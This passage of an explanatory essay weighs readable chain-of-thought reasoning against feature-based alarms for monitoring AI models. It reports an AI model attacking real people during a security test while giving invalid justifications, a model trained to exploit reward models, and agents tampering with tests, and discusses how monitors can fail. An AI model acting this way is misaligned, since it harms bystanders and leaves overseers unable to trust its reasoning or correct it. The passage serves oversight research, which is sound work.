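Developers report the same trend. According to the technology news site The Stack, GPT-6 Astra's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable.

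### Readable reasoning or evidence without descriptions

One response is that developers should keep models' reasoning in a form people can read, even if that makes the models less capable. People can read that reasoning to find out why a monitor raised an alarm, which they can't learn from an unnamed feature. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls monitoring this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Korbak, who worked at OpenAI when it released Astra, wrote at the time that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

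Readable reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. Sonnet 4.5 uses some information that it doesn't name, and models can give bad reasons for what they do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studies a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reruns, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

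Supporters can reply that the researchers could see the justifications were invalid only because they could read them. Written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful, and 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without written reasoning is much less than many agents' tasks require. It is less clear that developers will accept the tradeoff. TNW (2026) reports that the release of Astra led to a public dispute among people who had signed the 2025 paper, in which OpenAI's chief scientist warned of "a race into unmonitorability".

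The other response is that oversight can rest on causal and statistical evidence, whether or not the features have descriptions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could measure its effects. Similarly, developers can place some trust in a feature if it predicts tampering in new transcripts and suppressing it makes tampering rarer. Developers may also have made less progress here because they have tried less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, states that OpenAI was not using any other methods that look inside the model, though it was increasing its investment in alternatives.

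Doctors had many patients to learn from, but overseers have few examples of the outcomes they most want to prevent. They can create some by training models to misbehave, as with the version of Haiku that exploited reward models. A monitor built using such models might not work on one that developed the same behaviour by itself, and an overseer who can't describe the feature has little basis for guessing whether it will. The best reply is that a description doesn't guarantee that the monitor will work either, and that every monitor has to be tested on models unlike those used to build it.

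The case for keeping reasoning readable is stronger at present, partly because the alternative, an alarm built from features, depends on it. The engineer needed to know which transcripts were bad to build her alarm. An edited test is visible in the agent's actions, but reviewers often need to read its reasoning to tell whether the edit was an honest mistake. Developers would therefore benefit from building and calibrating feature alarms while that reasoning is still informative. The alarms could then catch some later cases where the agent writes nothing revealing, provided the feature still activates when the plan is unwritten. The engineer could begin to test this by asking the agent to work without written reasoning on tasks where tampering would show in its actions.
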